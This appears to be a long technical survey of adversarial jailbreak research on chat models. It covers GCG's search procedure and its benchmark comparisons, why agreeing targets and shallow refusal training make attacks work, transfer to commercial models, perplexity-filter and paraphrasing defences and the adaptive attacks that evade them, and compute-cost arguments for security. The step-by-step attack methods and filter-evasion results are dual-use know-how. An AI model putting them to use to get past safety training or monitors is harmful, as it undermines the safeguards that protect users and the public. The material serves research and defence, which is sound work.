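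The search's success rate depended heavily on the target token. On Falcon-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, it found a working prompt for 97% of the tokens that actually came next in the passage. It succeeded at least 89% of the time when the target was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the model's full ranking of next tokens, from most to least likely, the rate dropped to 46%.

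Surprisingly, among the 46% of targets that the search reached, very unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than fairly likely ones. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely outputs into the most likely. Safety training gives harmful replies a low starting probability, but this does not guarantee that they are out of reach.

The search may have missed prompts for some of the other 54%, so Bhargava and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. For a single attention layer, the component through which a transformer's tokens exchange information, they also prove a condition under which no prompt of a given length can produce a given output. This limit loosens in proportion to the length of the prompt. Nobody can yet apply it to a whole chat model, which stacks dozens of such layers with other calculations in between.

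None of the models in this study had safety training, and the targets were harmless single tokens, so the results support the conjecture but don't prove it. Bhargava and colleagues found that GCG was the best search method for prompts of four tokens or more. GCG had already confirmed the conjecture on Vicuna about a month after Carlini and colleagues published it.

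## A better search succeeds, July 2023

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack Zou and colleagues built, adds 20 tokens of near-nonsense to the end of a user's request. It got Vicuna to comply with 99 out of 100 harmful requests. Two members of the June team, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also worked on GCG.

Zou and colleagues say that the parts of GCG had all existed in very similar forms and that combining them made the attack work. Because they changed the search, the target string, and the number of prompts and models all at once, the 99% success rate alone does not show that weak search methods caused the failures in June.

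### A small change to AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt picks one position in the text, uses a gradient to shortlist tokens for it, and runs the model on the shortlist to find the best one. GCG leaves the choice of position until after the tests:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once on the current text. This gives the gradient at every position in the attacker's suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
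3. Make 512 copies of the text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies, and keep the copy with the lowest loss.

The program repeats these steps 500 times. The search is called "greedy" because it always takes the best swap it has tested, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

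One backward run produces the gradients for all positions, so the extra shortlists take almost no more computing. In each step, AutoPrompt uses all its exact tests on one position, while GCG spreads them across all 20, with about 26 for each.

Spreading the tests across positions helps when some positions matter much more than others. With 20 positions and 256 candidates for each, there are 5,120 shortlisted swaps. Suppose the best 1% of them, about 51 swaps, all lie at three positions. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it picks one of those three in 15% of steps and cannot find any of the 51 in the rest. GCG's 512 random draws include at least one of the 51 in more than 99% of steps. If the good swaps were spread evenly over the positions, AutoPrompt would also find some at every step, and spreading the tests would gain little.

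Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor" but found that it had a surprisingly large effect. They suggest that a version of ARCA that searched all positions at once might do better still, but they did not build one.

### How much computing each attack used

At each step, GCG tests 512 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single swaps, so GCG tests less than 0.1% of them exactly. Over 500 steps, it runs the model forward on 256,000 candidate texts.

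Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA. All four attacks used 20 tokens, 500 steps and the same target strings, but the amount of computing per step differed greatly. For PEZ and GBDA, which search among continuous values, the team optimised 16 texts in parallel and kept the best one at the end, so each attack needed 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward runs of the model. Even if a backward run takes twice as long as a forward run, PEZ and GBDA each used less than a tenth of GCG's computing.

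AutoPrompt had the same settings as GCG, with 512 tests per step and 256 tokens on a shortlist. Both numbers were large by the standards of 2020, when Shin and colleagues tested at most 100 tokens per step. But AutoPrompt used a single shortlist at each step, which offered only 256 different swaps, so at least half of its 512 tests must have been repeats. GCG drew from 5,120 swaps and would have repeated only about 5% of its tests, so it tried more distinct swaps with the same amount of computation.

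### The July comparison

The team wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, with two parts. The first is 500 harmful strings, such as threats and misinformation, averaging 16 tokens. The attacker's 20 tokens are the whole user message, and the attack succeeds only if the model writes the exact string. The second part is 500 harmful requests. The attacker adds the 20 tokens after the request, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

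The team attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. They used the first 100 items from each part and optimised a separate text for each item. In a further test, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests together and tried it on 100 new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent and the average loss on the harmful strings.

| Model | Attack | Exact string | Loss on the string | Single request | One suffix, 100 new requests |
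|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 2.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 2.3 | 11 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 0.5 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 0.1 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 0.9 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 0.3 | 56 | 84 |

The losses are probably averages per token, so small differences add up over a string. Over 16 tokens, a loss of 0.5 per token totals 8, which gives the whole string a probability of about one in 3,000. A loss of 0.1 totals 1.6, or a probability of about 20%. PEZ's loss of 2.3 totals about 37, or a probability of around one in 10¹⁶, so PEZ was far from succeeding.

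GCG's successes also make the comparison a known-answer test on a real chat model. GCG found 20-token messages that made Vicuna write 88 of the strings, so at least 88 of the problems were solvable. AutoPrompt solved 25, so its power on this task was at most 25/88, or 28%. PEZ and GBDA solved none, so their power was probably below 4%, about as low as GBDA's score on the known-answer problems in June.

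The same reasoning applies to ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna in June. If successful attacks also existed for 88% of the toxic phrases in that experiment, ARCA succeeded on at most 0.08/0.88, or 9%, of those phrases. This figure is only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different targets and the June attacks had to work inside an existing conversation. But the June phrases were much shorter and the attacker had more tokens, which should have made them easier to elicit than the strings in AdvBench.

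The choice of attack also affects how different the two models look. On exact strings, AutoPrompt succeeded eight times as often on Vicuna as on Llama-2, while GCG succeeded only about one and a half times as often. A tester who had only AutoPrompt would have greatly overestimated how much harder Llama-2 was to control. The success rate of AutoPrompt, the weaker attack, fell more sharply on the harder model, and the same may have happened to ARCA between LLaMA and Vicuna.

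### What the search, the target and the extra prompts contributed

The exact-string results best show the effect of the search method, because AutoPrompt and GCG had the same target, loss, number of steps and number of runs. AutoPrompt tests token swaps at one position per step, while GCG tests them across all positions. This change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2.

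The results for single requests are very different. AutoPrompt broke Vicuna on 95 of 100 requests, only four fewer than GCG. On Llama-2, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% and GCG on 56%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 requests per attack. A search method from 2020, with more computing and a new target string, was therefore enough to defeat Vicuna's refusals, so a weak search method can be only part of the reason the attacks of June 2023 failed.

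The change of target also helped. The June attacks tried to make the model open its reply with a toxic phrase, while the attacks on AdvBench's requests tried to make it open by agreeing. AutoPrompt's success rate rose from 25% to 95% on Vicuna and from 3% to 45% on Llama-2 when the goal changed from exact strings to requests. Some of this gain comes from the scoring, because only one output counts as success for an exact string, while any attempt to comply counts for a request. Neither team ran ARCA with an agreeing target, but ARCA had beaten AutoPrompt on nearly every earlier test, so it would probably have broken Vicuna as well.

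PEZ and GBDA still did poorly with the new target, with success rates of at most 11% on Vicuna and 0% on single requests to Llama-2. They also had far less compute, so the July results do not establish whether the methods or the budget caused the low rates. Later studies reran both methods under other conditions.

Optimising over several requests helped only where the search was already strong. GCG adds up the losses for all the requests and looks for one suffix that lowers the total. Before adding the gradients, it limits the size of each one so that no single request dominates the choice of tokens. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which worked better than using all 25 from the start.

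Searching for one suffix that works on 25 requests raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 56%, with a separate suffix for each request, to 88% on those 25 requests and 84% on new ones. Surprisingly, a shared suffix beat suffixes tailored to each request. One plausible reason is that a search on a single request can find shortcuts that lower the loss without producing a harmful answer, and few of these shortcuts work on 25 requests at once. The joint search also used more computing. Testing a candidate on all 25 requests takes 25 runs of the model, so 500 steps can take up to 6.4 million runs instead of 256,000. AutoPrompt's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 45% with one request to 36% with 25. On Vicuna, both methods were already close to 100%.

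Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had done this before because researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers. Those attacks have to keep the meaning of the text, since nonsense has no correct label and changing a classifier's answer with it proves little. Nonsense is a fair attack on a chat model, which should refuse a harmful request whatever text comes after it. But only recent models could give harmful answers worth extracting.

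### Why the attack asks for agreement

The usual target is "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the user's request. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to help. They told the model how to begin, but this rarely works alone. When Zou and colleagues added such an instruction to harmful requests, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4, but stayed at zero on two versions of Claude and on Google's PaLM 2.

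The team had two reasons not to target a complete harmful answer. A request has many possible harmful answers, and the one the attacker picks may be less likely than other, equally useful ones. A complete answer also works for only one request, whereas the same form of agreement fits them all. Targeting only the first word would be simpler, and a single token had often been enough in the June experiments with pictures. But in text, the search could then find a suffix with an instruction to ignore the request and do something harmless, which would also make "Sure" a likely first word. Restating the request in the target keeps the model on the subject.

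Chat models also often begin by agreeing, because developers train them to help with almost every request. The attacker has to move probability from one common opening, a refusal, to another, an agreement, which should be much easier than getting an insult in reply to a harmless question.

However, a low loss on the target does not guarantee success. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, examined GCG's runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that some suffixes with a low loss failed while others with a higher loss worked. In the failures, most of the remaining loss was on the first token of the target. A 16-token target with an average loss of 0.3 per token has a total loss of 4.8. If the loss is spread evenly, every token has a probability of about 74% and the model writes the whole target. If nearly all of it falls on the first token, that token has a probability below 1%. The model then starts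 with a refusal and never reaches the other 15 tokens, which the search had made almost certain.

The wording of the target has a large effect even when the search stays the same. In *PAL* (2024), changing only the format of the target string raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 56% to 80%. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested the standard target on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and manually reviewed 800 of the replies. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, realistic and on topic. By this rule, GCG failed about 90% of the time on all four models.

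When the attack failed, Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 usually began with the standard opening and then gave an incomplete or unserious answer. Even when Zhu and colleagues wrote that opening into the reply themselves, the success rate hardly rose, so no search method could have done much better with it. They then chose openings that suited each model, partly because Llama 3 tends to begin with "Here" rather than "Sure". This raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. Developers may have trained the newer models to recover from the standard opening, but any such training did not carry over to other openings.

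### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Several studies since 2024 have tried to explain why so much depends on how a reply begins. A harmful answer has to get past two points, which a simple product describes:

P(harmful answer) = P(agreeing opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model without safety training has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, so it answers 45% of the time. If safety training lowers the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the model answers less than 0.1% of the time and looks safe. An attacker who pushes the first number back up to 0.5 restores the original 45%. If training had also lowered the second number to 0.05, the same attack would succeed only 2.5% of the time.

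Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes how a model's replies begin. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the base version of the model, which has no safety training, and wrote the start of a refusal into its replies. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a refusal opening, and to 2.1% with the most effective one. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue a refusal, so safety training needed to do little more than make it start one.

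They also had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to the requests, and compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each point in those answers. The two models' probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than later on. When the experimenters began the chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With the first ten tokens, it did so in 51.5%.

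Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and they don't naturally write replies that start to help with a crime and then stop. RLHF scores the model on its own replies. Once the model learns to refuse at the start, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

They tested this explanation by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further to refuse 256 requests. Half the time, the refusal came after the opening of a harmful answer. Afterwards, the model continued harmfully from five harmful opening tokens in only 2.8% of cases, and its general helpfulness fell only slightly. GCG's success rate on AdvBench dropped from 65.6% to 19.0%. This is evidence that GCG relies on shallow refusals, but because some attacks still worked, GCG may have another way to succeed, or the new training may still have been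 too shallow.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why safety training has little effect after the first few tokens of a reply. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, while one with a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens produce almost no gradient and the model's behaviour at those positions hardly changes. The proof assumes a model that is nearly certain of every later token. In the paper's measurements, real models' probabilities level off at around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised case.

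On this account, a model tends to continue whatever it has started, and the beginning of the reply is only the easiest place to exploit that. Lyu and colleagues let a model write part of a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and asked it to continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it each produced harmful text in more than 75% of attempts. The extra training that Qi and colleagues had proposed protected Llama 2 much better against harmful openings than against passages in the middle. When the harmful text was 25 tokens long, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time at the opening and 18.4% in the middle. The experiment explains how refusals work, but chat users could not use it as an attack because they cannot write inside the model's reply.

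Newer models still have the weakness. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, treats it as established that safety training changes little beyond the first few output tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 25 tokens of a harmful answer were enough to cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, released in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time.

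### Where the suffix acts

In June, Carlini and colleagues blamed the low success rates on the fixed marker between the user's message and the model's reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG works mainly through that marker. They optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it, a small Google chat model, each on one harmful request. Then they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different parts of the text. The attacks almost always failed when they blocked the flow to the marker, but only occasionally when they blocked it to any other part.

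They also ran the reverse experiment, copying the model's internal activity at the marker from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. In most cases the failed attack then worked. The model computes its state at the marker from everything that comes before, and a good suffix can dominate that calculation. GCG's suffixes contributed about one and a half times as much to it as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request itself contributed very little. If refusal depends on the state at the marker, the model would then have almost no information about the request on which to base a refusal.

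This effect goes beyond making the model agree. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeing opening into the reply themselves, so the suffix no longer had to produce it, and then blocked the link again. Most of the attacks that had worked now failed. GCG's loss rewards only the opening, but the search seems to have found suffixes that also weaken the model's tendency to refuse later in the reply. That may be why GCG remained partly effective after Qi and colleagues trained their model to recover from harmful openings.

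It may also be why a suffix made for one request often works on others. Most of the 1,200 suffixes broke the model on more than 2% of the 741 requests tested, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also dominated the calculation at the marker most strongly. GCG therefore does not need 25 requests to find a general suffix, though a search on 25 requests favours such suffixes.

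### Commercial models

Zou and colleagues also tested their suffixes on commercial models whose weights they could not read. They optimised the suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna together, and in one run also on two versions of Guanaco, another family of open chat models. They then tried 388 harmful requests, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM 2, 47.9% on an early version of Claude, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, the highest rate was 8.0%, on GPT-4. The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it.

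Later work found the effect less general than these figures suggest. In the first version of *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a study of open chat models, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the attack with the same combinations of source models. They reproduced the result on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Suffixes found on Vicuna had no effect on average on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Gemma-7B, both trained on human preferences. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work even on the 13-billion-parameter version.

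Claude 2's 2.1% is ambiguous in the same way as the June results on Vicuna. Nobody outside Anthropic could compute a gradient through Claude, so the attack used suffixes made for other models. Zou and colleagues warn against taking the low rate as proof of robustness. Vicuna was trained to imitate ChatGPT, and attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its imitators than between unrelated models. The Claude chat interface also appeared to use a separate filter that blocked some messages before they reached the model. To find out how much Vicuna's origins affected transfer, they suggested building open imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and testing whether attacks made on those transferred better.

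## Whether hard search is itself a protection, from September 2023

GCG found short strings of text that could break Vicuna and Llama 2, but each search took up to 256,000 runs of the model. A developer could therefore make a weaker claim than robustness, that successful inputs exist but finding one takes so much computing that few attackers will bother. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) made the most careful case for this view and also described what would undermine it.

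### An attacker with a budget

Researchers who attack image classifiers limit how much the attacker may change a picture, so that it still looks normal to a person. Jain and colleagues argue that this limit makes little sense for a chat model. Nobody checks the messages by eye, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding the change and can write as much as the model will read. They propose limiting the attacker's computing instead, measured by how many times the model is run.

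"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" estimates that attacks like GCG need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks. In the paper's tests, the attacker had GCG's original budget of 513,000 model runs, spread over two models. The estimate fits an image attack that succeeds with a single gradient, as some can. But evaluators of image defences often run attacks for a thousand steps or more, which makes GCG's budget at most about 500 times as large.

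Jain and colleagues also assume a less informed attacker. They call robustness against someone with full access an "aspirational goal" and concentrate on attackers who cannot read the weights of the model or its filters. They point out that anyone who has a model's weights can train its refusals away and needs no adversarial text. Relying on secret weights departs from Kerckhoffs' principle, but they note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from secret parameters.

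Slow search also hinders defenders. Adversarial training, the defense that had held up best for image classifiers, needs fresh attacks at every training step, and a single GCG attack could take hours on several graphics cards. Jain and colleagues trained on handwritten harmful prompts instead. GCG succeeded 95% to 96% of the time with or without the extra training.

### What the filter caught

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a program can flag them by measuring how improbable they are. The usual measure is perplexity:

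perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all n tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and then "the" with probability 0.77, which gives "all the" a perplexity of 1.7. If every token had a probability of one in 10,000, the perplexity would be 10,000.

A filter that averages loss over a whole message can miss a strange ending on a long, ordinary request. If 60 normal tokens have an average loss of 3 and 20 strange ones an average loss of 7, the overall average is 4, which may look harmless. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which scores the text in blocks of ten tokens and flags the message if any block is too improbable. They set each filter's threshold at the highest value found among AdvBench's harmful requests, so the requests alone never triggered a filter.

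GCG succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna without a filter. The windowed filter caught every suffix on all five models tested, and the plain filter missed 1% of suffixes on one of them.

Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by adding a fluency term to GCG's loss:

combined loss = (1 − α) · target loss + α · perplexity term

With α, the weight on fluency, at 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix. Suffixes of ten tokens did better than those of 20, with a 52% success rate and 32% getting past the windowed filter. An attack has to get past the filter and also succeed against the model, so at least two thirds of these attacks still failed. Jain and colleagues would have expected an optimiser working on images to "quickly melt through the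 combined objective".

The filters also flagged ordinary prompts, on average 6% for the plain version and 9% for the windowed one. The windowed filter flagged 16% when Guanaco supplied the probabilities. These rates are a problem because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and wrongly flags 9% of ordinary prompts would flag 1,000 attacks and about 90,000 innocent messages per million prompts, so only about 1% of flagged prompts would be attacks. Jain and colleagues call blocking one ordinary request in ten "untenable" and suggest using the filter to decide which messages need further checks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that such a filter should work only against unreadable attacks.

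Paraphrasing was the other defence that looked promising. ChatGPT rewrote each message before the target model read it, which usually destroyed the suffix.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, message paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing cancelled almost all of the attack's effect. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the attack, so the defence had little to restore. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10% to 15%. GCG found an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser repeat a chosen string of ten tokens unchanged, so an attacker who knew the paraphrasing model could defeat the defence. Without that knowledge, the attack would probably be harder, but Jain and colleagues did not test how much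 harder.

"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" attributes the much greater success of filtering on text than on images to the weakness of the available search methods. It adds that this weakness might change rapidly, "Or it may not." Its open questions include whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computing for an attack on a given defence, and whether better text optimisers are possible. If they are, the security of language models would again resemble that of image classifiers.

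### Other searches against the same filter

The 20% pass rate depended as much on the attack, GCG with a fluency term, as on the filter. The next month, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search that produces readable text from the start. With a perplexity filter set to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, the success rate on Vicuna was 0% for plain GCG, 21% for GCG with a fluency term, and 88% for the new attack.

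The attack's suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for real user prompts, so the filter rated them as more natural than most genuine messages. To push the success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. The filter scored each suffix as a whole, and one that scored shorter windows of text might have caught a few more. An attack also counted as successful whenever the reply did not open with a stock refusal, and the team's own check found that this overstated the success rate on Vicuna by about ten percentage points. Neither limitation is nearly large enough to make the filter an effective defense.

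This attack was still slow. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own method, which uses no gradients. On one graphics card, the slower attack took more than an hour per request to reach a 70% success rate on Vicuna, while theirs reached 89% in under a minute and 66% in ten seconds. The time needed to break the same model had fallen by a factor of about 60 in four months.

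Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested the perplexity filter again with a stronger search. With the filter in place, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refused none of 50 harmful requests. On Llama 3, a short version of the attack, limited to about 51,000 tests per request, succeeded 88% of the time. That is a tenth of the tests Jain and colleagues had allowed, though each search started from the suffix found for the previous request and so benefited from earlier searches. When the same short search didn't account for the filter, it succeeded only 8% of the time, so a tester who ran only that version would have reported a strong defence.

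Search methods have kept improving, which answers Jain and colleagues' question about better optimisers. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports matching a standard attack with up to 100 times less computing by considering the range of replies a model might give, not only the most likely one. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new search algorithms and tested them under a fixed computing budget. On random target strings that some input was known to produce, their best algorithm reached a loss ten times lower than the best of 25 automatically tuned published methods. Most of the gains came from recombining parts of existing methods, which suggests that the field had not been close to the limit of what those parts could do.

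### Twelve defences, tested again

By 2025 the question extended well beyond perplexity filters. Developers had published many defences for language models, and most evaluations used a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search with a small budget. In a February 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues warned that the field risked repeating the history of image defences. They counted more than 50 published defences that later attacks broke. They also argued that testing with current automatic attacks overestimates the robustness of language models, because people still find jailbreaks that these attacks miss. Some simple rewordings that no automatic attack had found broke most leading models.

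They also expected weak defences to be harder to expose this time. Outsiders had exposed weak image defences by retesting them, which took modest computing. Language models are expensive to run and the attacks on them are inefficient, so few outsiders would have the resources or the incentive to retest their defences. On this argument, hard search protects a weak defence from scrutiny as well as from attack, and a determined criminal may have a larger budget than a university group.

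A large retest came eight months later, from a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve defences of four kinds: protective instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filter models, and checks that depend on a secret. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads for a user, such as an email. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. One model, trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. The most resistant filter still failed 71% of the time.

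The retest supports part of what Jain and colleagues had said. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based text search was still unreliable in 2025, and they generally recommend other approaches. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person succeeded every time. Attackers therefore had other methods that worked, even though gradient search over tokens was still hard.

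Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plentiful computing because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how long it could resist attack, so their results do not show how much computation a successful attack needs. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with modern encryption, but they do not count a few days on graphics cards as that kind of barrier. Trying every 128-bit encryption key takes about 3 × 10³⁸ guesses, while GCG's budget was about 5 × 10⁵ model runs. Even if one run needs a billion times as much arithmetic as one guess, trying every key would still take over 20 orders of magnitude more arithmetic than GCG's budget.

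### What a high price buys

Let C* be the smallest amount of computing with which any method, known or unknown, breaks a given model. A successful attack puts a ceiling on it:

C* ≤ cost of the cheapest attack that has worked so far

A failed attack does not set a minimum on the effort an attacker needs. Known attacks give only an upper bound on that effort, which new methods can lower but never raise. Any error in an estimate based on known attacks therefore makes the model look more secure than it is, as with the measured loss L̂ in tests of image classifiers.

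Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the most developed current version of the compute argument. They borrow the term "work factor", the effort needed to breach a system, and argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers. They measured how much computing per request, on average, an attack had used by the time it had broken a model on half of a set of harmful requests. One attack was GCG, and another picked at random from eight handwritten jailbreak templates. The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open chat model, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

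| Model size (parameters) | GCG | Handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 |

Breaking the largest model with GCG took 20 times as many resources as breaking the smallest, but with the templates it took only 2.8 times as many. Since an attacker can choose the method that takes fewer resources, the smaller figure matters more. Within ten tries, the templates worked on 94% of requests to the largest model.

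Extra safety training did not reliably increase the computation an attack needed either. On another open model, Qwen3-4B, GCG did not succeed on half the requests within its compute limit. On a version with additional safety training, it succeeded on half of them with 189 trillion operations, while the computation needed by the templates rose slightly, from 21.2 trillion operations to 24.5 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no attacks adapted to a defence and ran each attack for at most ten steps, so their figures show only how much computation particular methods needed at small scale.

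Reusing an attack further reduces the search needed per success. By Zou and colleagues' figures for Llama 2, finding a separate GCG suffix for each request took about 457,000 runs per success. Their shared suffix took up to 6.4 million runs to find, but if an attacker used it on 1,000 requests at its 84% success rate, that would be about 7,600 runs per success, a sixtieth as many. People who copy the suffix from a website don't have to search at all. Developers can block a string once they know it, but an automatic search can produce more.

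Making attacks harder to find still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a way round the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The institute attributes such gains to additional layers of protection, including monitoring models that check conversations. But it has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, and it found much less progress on other kinds of misuse and on models with public weights.

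The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay malicious uses, giving governments and companies time to prepare. Delay is a reasonable goal for a defence known to make attacks harder only temporarily, but it requires someone to keep measuring how much effort an attack takes.

### Proving a minimum

Some researchers have tried to prove a guarantee instead of inferring one from failed attacks. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a message, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's replies. It came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, but *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that the certificate assumes an attack always fails once a set number of characters change. In tests with real attacks, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper replaces the assumption with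 a weaker, probabilistic one, which still has to be based on measurements of known attacks.

Chen and colleagues proved robustness guarantees for filters that judge a randomly altered copy of each message. Against their strong search, which had defeated the perplexity filter, randomised defences appeared 62% to 88% robust. They doubted those figures because 20 tokens of the attacker's choosing should be enough to change what a message means. They suspected that the randomness was obstructing the search, as it had for image classifiers. The proven guarantees are much weaker. For a filter built on GPT-4o, they rule out attacks that change up to an average of about two tokens. For a filter built on Llama 3, the average was about six, with changes allowed only in a region at the end of the message.

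The true robustness of these filters lies somewhere between what the proof guarantees and what the failed attack suggests, and the gap is wide. The proofs hold against any search method, including ones nobody has invented, but only if the attacker changes a limited number of tokens. They don't show how much computing it would take to find a successful attack that changes more.

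## Old and new methods run side by side, 2024 to 2026

By early 2024, researchers had published many ways to attack a chat model, but nobody could say which worked best. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, and the comparisons in those papers rarely overlapped. Experimenters had not agreed on how long a reply to generate before scoring it, which alone could change a success rate by up to 30%. The team designed HarmBench as a common test and used it to compare four of the six older programs with GCG on the same models.

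### The benchmark and its judge

HarmBench consists of 510 harmful requests and a fixed procedure for scoring attacks on them. Of the requests, 110 come with a picture and 400 use only text. The text requests include 200 "standard behaviours", which are short, self-contained requests much like those in AdvBench. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, and the last 100 supply background material that the answer has to use. Attack designers may tune their attacks on only 100 of the 510 requests. Every model writes 512 tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. The first round of tests covered 18 attacks and 33 models.

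Earlier studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. This rule misjudges replies that refuse and then help anyway, or that politely change the subject. Mazeika and colleagues tested several judges on replies that began with a refusal and then complied, harmless paragraphs picked at random, and harmful answers to some other request. The phrase list classified only 32% of them correctly. On a set of 600 hand-labelled replies, its results matched the labels about 70% of the time.

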